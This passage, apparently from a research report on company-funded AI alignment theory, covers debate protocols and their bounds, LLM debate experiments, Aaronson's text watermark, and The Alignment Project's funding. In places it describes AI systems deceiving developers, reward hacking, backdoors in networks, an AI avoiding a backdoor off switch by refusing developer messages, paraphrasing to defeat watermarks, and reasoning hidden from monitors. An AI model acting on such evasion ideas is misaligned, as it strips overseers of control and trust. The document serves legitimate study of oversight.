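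If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, one false entry overturns the majority. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that entry, so the argument is too sensitive. She therefore loses under a limit of 4 even if all 50 are sound. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable when fallible people make the judgments, since one misjudged paper would reverse the conclusion.

The limit is based on *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the study of how many bits of its input an algorithm has to read. A block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all the answers reverses the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and the weights in every block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights, and it equals the stability parameter *ρ*.

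In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she lied about must form a block, so their weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most *ρ*. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. After *d* levels, the probability that he has followed a lie all the way to the person at the bottom is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

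With 99 sub-claims per step and a depth of 3, the costs compare as follows:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check every claim at the bottom | 99³ | 970,299 |
| Sample, with sensitivity 4 | 4³ | 64 |
| Sample, with sensitivity 50 | 50³ | 125,000 |

A single debate with sensitivity 4 catches a lie at least one time in 64, so 293 debates are enough to catch one with 99% probability. A person answers one question at the end of each debate. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human opinion in total, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 claims.

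The new guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. Training is usually more stable when honesty is dominant. Bob's work also doesn't grow exponentially with extra sub-claims when the right weights are obvious, as in the majority vote, but the weights may be hard to compute for a complicated rule.

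The proof treats the human judge's answer as the truth, so an honest Alice never loses, but real judges make mistakes. If a judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. Anyone who used the protocol would have to put each question to several people or accept a few losses.

### The price of treating judgment as a black box

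Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees the whole tree of claims and can question Alice without limit. They count only the questions it puts to the human oracle, including Bob's predictions of human opinion. If every step has sensitivity at least *ρ* and the tree has depth *d*, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)*ρ*ᵈ of these questions. For *ρ* = 4, *d* = 3 and 90% reliability, that is 52.

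Whatever questions the checker tends to ask, there is some set of bottom-level claims that it rarely checks but that would reverse the overall answer if the human judgments on them changed. If only those judgments change, the checker almost always gets the same evidence as before, so it must give the wrong answer in one of the two cases.

This works only because the oracle may be any function, so its answer to one question reveals nothing about its answer to another. Human judgment is more regular, since someone who finds one argument convincing will probably find a close paraphrase convincing too. Earlier theorists had good reasons for ignoring such regularities, and in 2025 Irving and Simon Marshall of UK AISI argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it holds for every oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that debate can settle more problems only if theorists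 relax the assumption that the oracle may be any function. They doubt that the method behind IP = PSPACE can help, but they leave room for a milder assumption.

### One prover instead of two

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved a related impossibility result in 2025 for proofs with a single prover. If a computation makes many queries to an arbitrary oracle, and the result depends on every answer being right, a verifier has to check all of them. Therefore, no efficient single-prover method can work for every computation that queries an oracle.

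Chen and colleagues, at MIT, got around this in July 2026 by restricting either the computation or the oracle. Their first restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The most efficient of their protocols for this case has three stages:

1. The prover carries out the computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions it asked and all the answers. It can't change the list afterwards without being caught.
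2. It proves, by a standard method from 1992 due to Joe Kilian, that it knows a list matching the fingerprint for which the computation gives the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

If more than 1% of the answers are false, a few hundred random checks will probably find a false one, as with the contract in the previous section. If 1% or fewer are false, a 1%-robust computation gives the right output anyway.

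This protocol is secure only if the prover has limited computing power, since an unlimited prover could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues give other versions that are secure against unlimited provers but need more rounds of interaction.

The second restriction requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to ask only one question, however fragile the computation is. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier checks the second against the oracle at a random point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false answer polynomial almost certainly fails the check.

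Human judgment seems unlikely to fit this description. The verifier must be able to query the oracle at arbitrary points of a mathematical field, most of which don't correspond to any question a person could read. Chen and colleagues give a database as an example. A database can always be extended to such a polynomial, but somebody would have to compute the extension and answer queries to it.

Robustness is the more promising assumption and is closely related to sensitivity. Suppose a drug claim requires one pivotal trial to be sound and a majority of 99 smaller studies to be positive, and Alice says 66 of them are. One false answer about the pivotal trial reverses the conclusion, so the computation isn't even 1%-robust, and uniform spot checks would usually miss the trial. The computation's fractional block sensitivity is still only about 4.9, because Bob can give the pivotal trial a weight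 of 1 and check it about a fifth of the time.

For a single step, then, robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. Li and colleagues nonetheless call the two frameworks incomparable, because the MIT protocols need an explicit description of the whole computation upfront, whereas in a debate Alice can invent the breakdown as she goes. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that people don't know how to do themselves, which are the tasks where supervision matters most.

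### How little the judge has to read

These results limit the debaters' work or the number of human opinions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) instead counts the bits the judge reads. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge can read and still decide correctly when the honest debater plays well. The debate can be any length.

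If a circuit computes the function with *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the judge needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits. Alice, who argues that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts this or writes the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take three more, and checks them against one line of the gate's truth table. If the output is really 1, Alice must either get some gate wrong or write 1 for the final output, and Bob can point to that gate. For a circuit of a million gates, log₂ *s* is about 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits.

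No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. If all *n* input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach every one, so ℓ is at least log₂ *n*, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge toss coins saves at most about three bits.

The main theorem uses the same method to reduce the judge's work. Every PSPACE question can be decided by a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a circuit can carry out that judge's computation. After the debate, Alice writes out the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob points to an error. The number of bits the judge reads is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of steps the full computation would have taken.

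Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can be fully described by a polynomial-size table that lists which position to read next after each possible sequence of answers. Together, these results show that the functions with a debate query complexity of order log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

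Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a million-bit input, for which they say the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This figure assumes that the judge's circuit is about as large as the input. If the circuit has a million gates for every input bit, the bound is 43 bits, still a tiny fraction of the input.

But bits are a poor measure of a person's effort. The 23 bits include the location of one entry in a million-entry transcript, and the judge has to know what that entry means. The PSPACE theorem also requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone can write down as a circuit. The paper lists limited debaters, opaque judges and questions about human values as open problems, so it doesn't remove the obstacles the other protocols try to address.

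One consequence lies outside AI, in circuit complexity. Proving that a particular function in NP needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates. The best known bound for any explicit function of this kind is about 5*n*, so even this small advance in the theory of debate would be a breakthrough in that field.

### Experiments with language models

In early experiments with written arguments, one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. By 2024 the results were better. That year, Khan and others published *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, whose title states its finding, and Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and others published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Li and colleagues read this work as some evidence that debate helps certain limited model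 judges check other models more accurately.

More recently, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to consult. The researchers first recorded what each model believed, then gave the judge a persona likely to disagree, and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. A model could thus stick to its view or tell the judge what the judge wanted to hear. Models argued better for what they believed, which gives some support to the hope that honesty has an advantage in debate, but the support is weaker than it looks because a model may sincerely believe something false.

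The largest recent test of judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). It covers five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The experiments were designed so that judges were unlikely to know the answers already and the researchers could attribute improvements to the debate. The researchers also tried several ways of combining judges' verdicts. People became more accurate, but weaker language models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines.

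Training a model takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers would like a weaker model to stand in for the human judge. This year's results on how well that works are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weak judge has to reward a stronger model, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking when debate is part of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The nearest thing to debate in large-scale training may be DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 mathematical reasoning system in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

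Little of this work tests the theorems. Most experiments have given the two debaters the same role, apart from who speaks first, whereas prover-estimator debate needs one side to propose and the other to estimate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends that experimenters use these separate roles, and suggests reading the estimator's probabilities from the likelihood that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false". Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debates between real models show the logarithmic scaling they proved, and Chen and colleagues list experimental validation first among their future work.

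A debate experiment can also succeed without testing the hardest problem, obfuscated arguments. If the dishonest debater never tries one, the judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it would work. In her exchange with Irving, Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with a few questions, and requiring very high reliability rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline. Pfau proposed a test for stable arguments in which two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one has to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence could support that argument.

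### Who paid

Google DeepMind contributed mainly the time of Jonah Brown-Cohen, an author on all three debate papers, and Georgios Piliouras, an author on two. Irving did his work on prover-estimator debate at UK AISI, and the corrected version lists him at an organisation called Resolution. Of the other three authors, Lijie Chen is at Berkeley, and Li and Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin. *Debate is efficient with your time* has six authors, two of whom also worked at UK AISI.

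The company's share is smallest in the newest debate paper, where only one of the four authors, Brown-Cohen, is on its staff. A grant to Scott Aaronson from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported Li, and an institute of the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. The sum of weights that Bob minimises is essentially a quantity that Aaronson defined in 2008, in a paper on quantum computing.

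The single-prover paper has three authors, all at MIT. They thank UK AISI's Alignment Project, and one of them, Zoe Xi, also held a fellowship named after the internet company Akamai. OpenAI has committed money to the Alignment Project, but the acknowledgement doesn't show whose contribution supported this paper.

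## Paying theorists outside the company

Most of the theory so far came from companies' own staff, often working with universities. OpenAI has also paid theorists who kept their academic posts. It hosted the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson from 2022 to 2024, and in February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project.

### A quantum theorist at OpenAI

Aaronson is best known for his work on quantum computing. Readers of his blog asked what would get him to work on AI alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. Jan Leike, first author of the gridworlds paper and by then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

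Aaronson described his job in *OpenAI!* (June 2022) as thinking about the theoretical foundations of AI safety, particularly what computational complexity could contribute. He planned to stay a year but stayed two. He worked mostly from Texas, kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre and his students, and signed a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's researchers had approached Aaronson with theorems such as IP = PSPACE, which they saw as a model for supervising a powerful AI. He found safety researchers more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. He attributed this largely to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper and had been his undergraduate student at MIT.

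He began with three possible topics:

- learning in dangerous environments, where a single wrong query can kill the learner;
- what it means to explain a neural network's output, and how hard such explanations are to find;
- how weaker agents can verify the behaviour of stronger ones.

The last is closest to debate. Recognising a good picture of a cat is easier than producing one, but in machine learning the gap is much smaller than the one theorists expect between solving the hardest NP problems and checking their solutions. Developers can also use a model that generates pictures to improve one that judges them. Aaronson wanted to know whether theorists could prove that something similar happens in a simple mathematical model, and whether debates between AI systems could widen the gap.

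In their weekly calls, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, encouraged Aaronson's projects but said he really wanted the mathematical definition of goodness, which Aaronson promised to keep thinking about.

### How the watermark works

Halfway through his first year, Aaronson said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that he had looked for projects that addressed a real safety worry, could be added to existing systems and could benefit from theoretical computer science. His main project was a text watermark, a hidden signal in a model's choice of words that would later show where the text came from. The watermark was meant to make it harder to pass off the model's writing as human, for example in student essays or mass propaganda.

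A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then picks one at random. The watermark leaves the model alone and changes only how the server picks:

1. For each candidate token, the server takes the sequence made up of the last few tokens and the candidate, and feeds it to a pseudorandom function with a secret key. The function returns a number between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
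2. If the candidates are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest number.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates the number for every sequence in it and adds them up. An unusually high total means that the text probably came from the model.

Suppose a text has 300 tokens and the model had two equally likely candidates for each. In text from another source, the numbers average ½, so the total is about 150, with a standard deviation of 5. In watermarked text, each number is the larger of two random numbers, which averages ⅔, so the total is about 200. Text from another source exceeds a threshold of 175 less than once in a million times. A reader without the key notices nothing, because each candidate is equally likely to have the higher number.

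Candidates usually have different probabilities, and picking the highest number would then choose unlikely words too often. Aaronson's lecture left out this case as more technical. The rule now associated with his scheme raises each candidate's number *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the candidate's probability, and picks the highest result. Here is an example with invented numbers for the next word after "The weather was":

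| Candidate | Probability *p* | Secret number *r* | *r* to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| mild | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The server writes "mild", although "wet" has the highest secret number.

The rule leaves every probability unchanged. A candidate's result is below *x* with probability *x*ᵖ. The other candidates' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so all their results are below *x* with probability *x*¹⁻ᵖ. The chance that the candidate wins is therefore

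∫₀¹ *p* *x*ᵖ⁻¹ · *x*¹⁻ᵖ d*x* = ∫₀¹ *p* d*x* = *p*

Over all possible secret numbers, "mild" is chosen 30% of the time, just as it would be without a watermark. This guarantee applies to a single choice made with fresh numbers. The same preceding words always give the same numbers, so a user who asked the same question twice would get the same answer unless the server added something else to the calculation.

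### How much text it needs

Aaronson proved an upper bound on how many tokens a detector needs to reach a given confidence. The bound depends on the average entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how much choice the model has at each token. If only one token in ten in the 300-token example had been an open choice, the simple total would need 100 times as much text to give an equally clear signal. A list of the first hundred primes carries almost no watermark because the model has no choice about what comes next.

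Hendrik Kirchner, later first author on *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, built a working prototype at OpenAI. A few hundred tokens seemed enough in practice.

The watermark survives light editing. If the sequences are five tokens long, changing one token affects at most five of them. Ten changes in the 300-token text would affect at most 50 sequences and reduce the expected total from 200 to about 192, still well above the threshold. But if another AI system paraphrases the whole text, nearly all the sequences change and the total falls back to about 150. Aaronson acknowledged that his scheme couldn't detect text paraphrased this way.

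OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the archive. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases but could reveal how other people had used the model.

### What became of it

Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year but OpenAI had not released it. It also described a long internal debate and a company survey in which nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the technology would put them off. OpenAI responded that people could defeat the watermark by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

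Aaronson's theorem doesn't help with the commercial problem. If one company watermarks its text and its competitors don't, people who want to hide their use of AI can switch to a competitor.

### A secret off switch and a deadly game

Two of Aaronson's other ideas are closer to the work on shutdown. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other computer scientists showed how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network. A secret input makes the network produce whatever its trainer chose, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can feasibly detect the backdoor, even by examining every parameter. The result seemed to weaken the hope of understanding networks by looking inside them.

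Aaronson proposed using a backdoor as an off switch. The developers would train an AI to shut down, or hand over control, when it received an input that only they knew. Even if the AI suspected this and could edit its own parameters, it shouldn't be able to remove the backdoor without rebuilding itself from scratch, which might destroy abilities it wanted to keep. Unlike utility indifference, this doesn't depend on the AI's goals. But the AI could try to avoid receiving the input, such as by refusing to read messages from its developers. Also, nobody had shown that the construction works for deep networks.

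Aaronson's model of a dangerous environment was the computer game Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares to learn where the mines are and loses on hitting one. Playing it optimally is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and Aaronson knew of no useful bounds on how often a perfect player would win. A commenter on his 2022 post pointed out a related result that planning almost optimally under uncertainty over a long period is NP-hard in dangerous environments but feasible in safe ones, where the learner can recover from any mistake.

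### Does a watermark count as alignment work?

A watermark is better described as a safeguard against misuse, because it protects against people who hide their use of AI. It doesn't change how an AI system acts, so it doesn't make the system follow its developers' intentions. A model that deceives its users would still deceive them if its text were watermarked.

Aaronson argued in an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that if researchers can't stop a language model from giving bomb-making advice, they have little hope of aligning a system smarter than people. He compared alignment to the P versus NP problem. Theorists haven't solved it, but they have solved many smaller problems that probably had to be solved first.

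Filan objected that the most worrying systems might be clever enough to anticipate their developers and deceive them. Aaronson expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, with clumsy attempts first. He mentioned a case in which someone asked a model to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The code included a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five, which revealed the special treatment.

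This is a good argument for studying deception in current models, but the watermark doesn't do that. The off switch is more clearly alignment work because it concerns whether people can control the system. The watermark still counts as theory-heavy work, since its scheme and the bound on detection don't depend on Kirchner's prototype.

### What Aaronson concluded about theory

Aaronson told Filan that progress in science requires either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need an external way to find out when they are wrong. Quantum computing had a theory decades before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had huge amounts of data and almost no theory. He thought alignment had lacked both for decades, which had kept him away from the field since he first encountered it in the 2000s.

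Models such as GPT-3 changed his mind because researchers could test safety ideas on them. In 2022 he also credited Christiano and others with laying the foundations of a mathematical theory, though he called it extremely primitive. In the 2023 interview he said AI safety still had no mathematical theory, but researchers could now formulate theories and see which gave useful insights.

He also pointed out that computer scientists can verify a program only if they can specify what it should do, and that nobody can specify "the AI being nice to humans". Debate theorists face the same obstacle, so they treat human judgment as an oracle.

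Aaronson continued to work on the theory with other funding. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a three-year, $1.65 million grant to his university for research he leads on AI safety and complexity theory. The foundation's partner Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant.

### OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project

OpenAI's 2026 grant left the choice of research to the UK AI Security Institute, which had launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

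OpenAI gave two main reasons for its contribution. The first was a division of labour. OpenAI said that companies like it are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that they "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of inquiry. Having a comparative advantage in something means giving up less than others would to do it. A researcher with access to an unreleased model gives up much more by spending a year on a proof than a university theorist does.

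The other reason was that OpenAI wanted some research that would still matter if today's methods stopped working, since progress towards artificial general intelligence might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. It described this research as foundational, conceptual and uncorrelated with its own. Companies rarely say so directly that theory is worth funding because their own approach might fail.

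OpenAI says its money affects only how many already-vetted proposals the fund can afford, not which ones it selects. The dates support this, since applications closed in September 2025 and shortlisted applicants submitted full proposals in October, four months before the grant.

However, the rules did allow funders some influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written before OpenAI joined, lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's statement therefore amounts to a promise not to use a power the rules gave the original backers.

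### Who gave what

Total funding now exceeds £27 million, of which £5.6 million is from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) among the other backers but gives no sum for any of them. AWS provides computing resources. The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered grantees up to £5 million of computing access.

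The remaining backers are mostly public bodies and charities, including research agencies in Britain and Canada. Google is not a backer, although Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind is on the expert advisory board. Two other advisers, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theoretical computer scientists who have publicly endorsed the fund's interest in provable guarantees.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

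### How much of it is theory

The institute wanted theorists to apply. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, announced a related conference on a forum for users of the proof-checking program Lean, and said that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people new to the subject. Officially, the fund had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025).

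The list of suggested problems in complexity theory goes well beyond improving debate protocols. AISI asks, for example:

- How can a judge tell whether ten pieces of evidence from an AI are independent, or one piece repeated in ten forms?
- Can theorists make informal arguments, such as "these facts look unrelated, so treat them as independent", precise enough for a computer to check?
- When can a defender detect or neutralise a backdoor, and could a backdoor serve as a security measure?

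The last question is close to Aaronson's proposal of 2022.

The institute hasn't classified the 60 projects as theory or experiment, and many combine the two. Its announcement describes three of the 60. Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, describes another.

| Project | Led by | What it studies | Type |
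|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy, Stanford | How training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk | Theory |
| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Rules and incentives that keep AI systems under control | Theory |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi, Stanford | What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
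| Precision optimisation | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A training method whose results follow a known probability distribution | Theory tested at scale |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | System-building |
| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Experiment |

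Two of the six are clearly theoretical, and the fund also supported the MIT paper on single-prover alternatives to debate. The six aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of the 60 is theory.

The economists' project applies mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. Bergemann and Morris will also study "memory design". A company can't make a human negotiator forget what a client revealed last week, but it can build an AI that forgets, so it can shape the AI's behaviour in ways that aren't possible with people.

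The grant conditions suit some theorists better than others. Proposals must be "actionable", with clear outputs and a plan for how others will use them, and the recommended length is 6 to 24 months. Getting from doubly-efficient debate to the prover-estimator protocol took two years, the longest recommended grant length.

### The second round

When OpenAI joined the fund in February 2026, the British government said a second round would open that summer. The institute now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The fund has therefore run one round, which was already under way when OpenAI contributed.

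### Two ways to buy theory

Aaronson chose his own problems at OpenAI, but he did so in regular conversation with the company's researchers and looked for ideas that could go into its products. Applicants to The Alignment Project also propose their own research, but it must fit the institute's priorities. The institute admits that these partly reflect what its own teams and collaborators have worked on, which is why so many of the questions concern debate. Shortlisted applicants refine their proposals with one of the institute's researchers before a separate panel assesses them.

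The terms of Aaronson's contract aren't public. His non-disclosure agreement covered proprietary information, but he could speak freely about safety. OpenAI had the working prototype and decided whether to release it. Grantees of The Alignment Project own any intellectual property, but the Project receives a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, in principle including its backers. These terms matter little for a theorem, which anyone can use once it is published.

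OpenAI learned about the watermark while Aaronson was still working on it, and one of its engineers could test it straight away. The grant doesn't give the company this kind of access. Grantees report to the Project's team, and OpenAI's competitors can read their published proofs on the same terms as OpenAI. The proofs will affect OpenAI's systems only if someone on its staff reads them and finds a use for them.

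## Why companies backed these projects

OpenAI has given public reasons for its grant to The Alignment Project, but neither it nor Google DeepMind has published the internal reasoning behind the other projects. The best evidence is what the researchers have said in interviews, talks and blog posts, and the strategy summaries from Google DeepMind's safety team. Most of these accounts came after the company had committed its money, so they are better evidence of how people justified the work than of why a manager approved it. Six explanations are plausible, and each fits some cases better than others.

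### A senior sponsor with a theoretical background

On this explanation, theory survives where someone senior understands it and protects it.

DeepMind is the strongest case. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, name Shane Legg, the company's co-founder, as their team's executive sponsor. Legg had worked with Marcus Hutter. Hutter is the theorist behind AIXI, a mathematical model of general intelligence (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Marcus Hutter*), and supervised Tom Everitt's doctorate. The biography for a talk by Everitt (2022) calls his thesis the first PhD thesis fully focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and says he was by then leading a small DeepMind team on causal approaches. Legg also signed a 2021 post in which Everitt and colleagues say they are developing a formal theory because training often shapes incentives in subtle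 and surprising ways. These connections may have helped the work win support, but this is an inference.

Legg's sponsorship covered the whole safety team, though, most of which runs experiments. He co-wrote the early papers on incentives but not *Discovering Agents* or either paper on world models, so the theory continued without him as a co-author. Anthropic is a counterexample, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, yet none of the cases came from its staff. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the company's debate research, traces that research to the 2018 paper, but it mainly describes a plan to have AI systems debate with a human moderator.

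Aaronson writes in *Openness on OpenAI* (2024) that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever recruited him to OpenAI and then served as his bosses. Both had resigned by May 2024, and OpenAI was splitting up the Superalignment team they led. Aaronson's leave was due to end that summer anyway, so his case doesn't show whether the work would have continued without them.

Google DeepMind may provide a better test of whether theory research depends on protection by senior leaders. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes a profound change in Google's AI organisation, with Hassabis becoming chairman. If theory research there depends on such protection, its output could change over the next few years.

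### Low cost and shared pay

A theorist needs a salary but very little computing time, and a university or charity may pay for part of the project. A manager can therefore approve theoretical work without giving up much else.

The incentives and corrigibility papers were cheap for the companies because Oxford, Toronto and several charities paid some of the researchers. Shah and colleagues write that much of the causal work involves outside collaborators. Aaronson's position was also cheap. He told AXRP (2023) that OpenAI offered to pay his salary so that he didn't have to teach, and asked him only to visit every month or two.

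The 2018 debate paper and both world-model papers list only company affiliations, so companies have backed this work without splitting salaries with another institution. Some of the work also had costs beyond salaries. OpenAI hired judges for its human debates in 2019, and it gave The Alignment Project $7.5 million. None of the first-hand accounts gives low cost as a reason for backing the work, though it probably made approval easier.

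Theory's low cost also makes it easy to do outside the labs. When Paul Christiano announced his Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, he was its only researcher and was working on theory.

### Results that leading conferences accept

Managers and future recruits recognise a theorem accepted by a leading conference as an achievement for the research group, even if no product uses it.

Several of these projects earned academic recognition. Shah and colleagues note that the 2024 world-model paper received an honourable mention at ICLR. The paper on doubly-efficient debate appeared at ICML, *Agent Incentives* at AAAI, and both *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Human Control* at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

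A paper's acceptance can help a group defend its next project, but it can't explain why a company paid for the first one, because it comes after most of the work is finished. Companies and researchers also publicized their work in other ways. OpenAI promoted the 2018 debate paper through its own website and a public game, and Aaronson presented his watermark in a lecture.

### A route to a training method or a test

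Perhaps companies pay for a theorem when someone can explain how it might change training or testing. The researchers' accounts support this explanation more than any other.

Irving and colleagues begin their abstract by saying that AI systems need to learn complex human goals to be useful in the real world. Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* introduces debate as a way to learn what people want and as part of OpenAI's work on scaling up safe training. Barnes and colleagues describe the 2019 human experiments as following from Irving and colleagues' paper.

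At Google DeepMind, theory also shaped what the experimenters expected. When debaters can see information the judge can't, debate should in theory be about as good as showing the judge everything, according to Shah and colleagues, but in their experiments with language models it was significantly worse. When judge and debaters had the same information, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team suspected that the models were poor judges, and planned to train better judges before training the debaters. It also expected a theoretical solution to obfuscated arguments to influence which protocols it tested.

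The team gave similar reasons for its causal research. Shah and colleagues say it informs safety methods that manage an agent's incentives, and could help them design checks on whether an agent behaves consistently over long periods.

A newer piece of theory has an even clearer use in assessing whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. On difficult tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to get the right answer, so a monitor can check the text for bad intentions. New kinds of model might be able to reason more without writing anything down. Shah and Farquhar report that their team defined a measure called opaque serial depth to assess how far the argument for monitoring still holds for a new design, and then applied its ideas on monitoring to a text model called DiffusionGemma.

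Shah's planning horizon is long enough for some theory. In the 2026 interview *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says the team usually looks three months to five years ahead. The two years between doubly-efficient debate and the prover-estimator protocol fall within that range.

Other projects had only a vague route to practical use. In the 2019 talk *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt argued that understanding incentives would become more important as systems became more capable. In the introduction to the causal group's later blog series, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hoped their theory would help designers avoid risky kinds of agent and help regulators decide what counts as evidence of safety. Designers can't train directly for shutdown instructability, because they would need to know the person's true utility function.

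OpenAI recruited Aaronson hoping to adapt theorems such as IP = PSPACE, but he told AXRP that he never got beyond the analogy. He made progress only after he asked how people would misuse GPT, which led to the watermark. He advised starting with a problem that is "more annoying than existential".

### Usefulness for capability as well as safety

A company has more reason to fund safety research if the same results also make its models more capable.

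Companies may have backed some of this research because it could also improve their models. The world-model papers fit this explanation best, because they discuss what general agents need to learn at least as much as how to make them safe. Debate fits too, since a method that rewards correct answers to hard questions would also make a model more useful. Irving, explaining his move to government, wrote that technical safety work in companies also speeds up AI progress. He thought the case for doing it was often correct but was uneasy about it.

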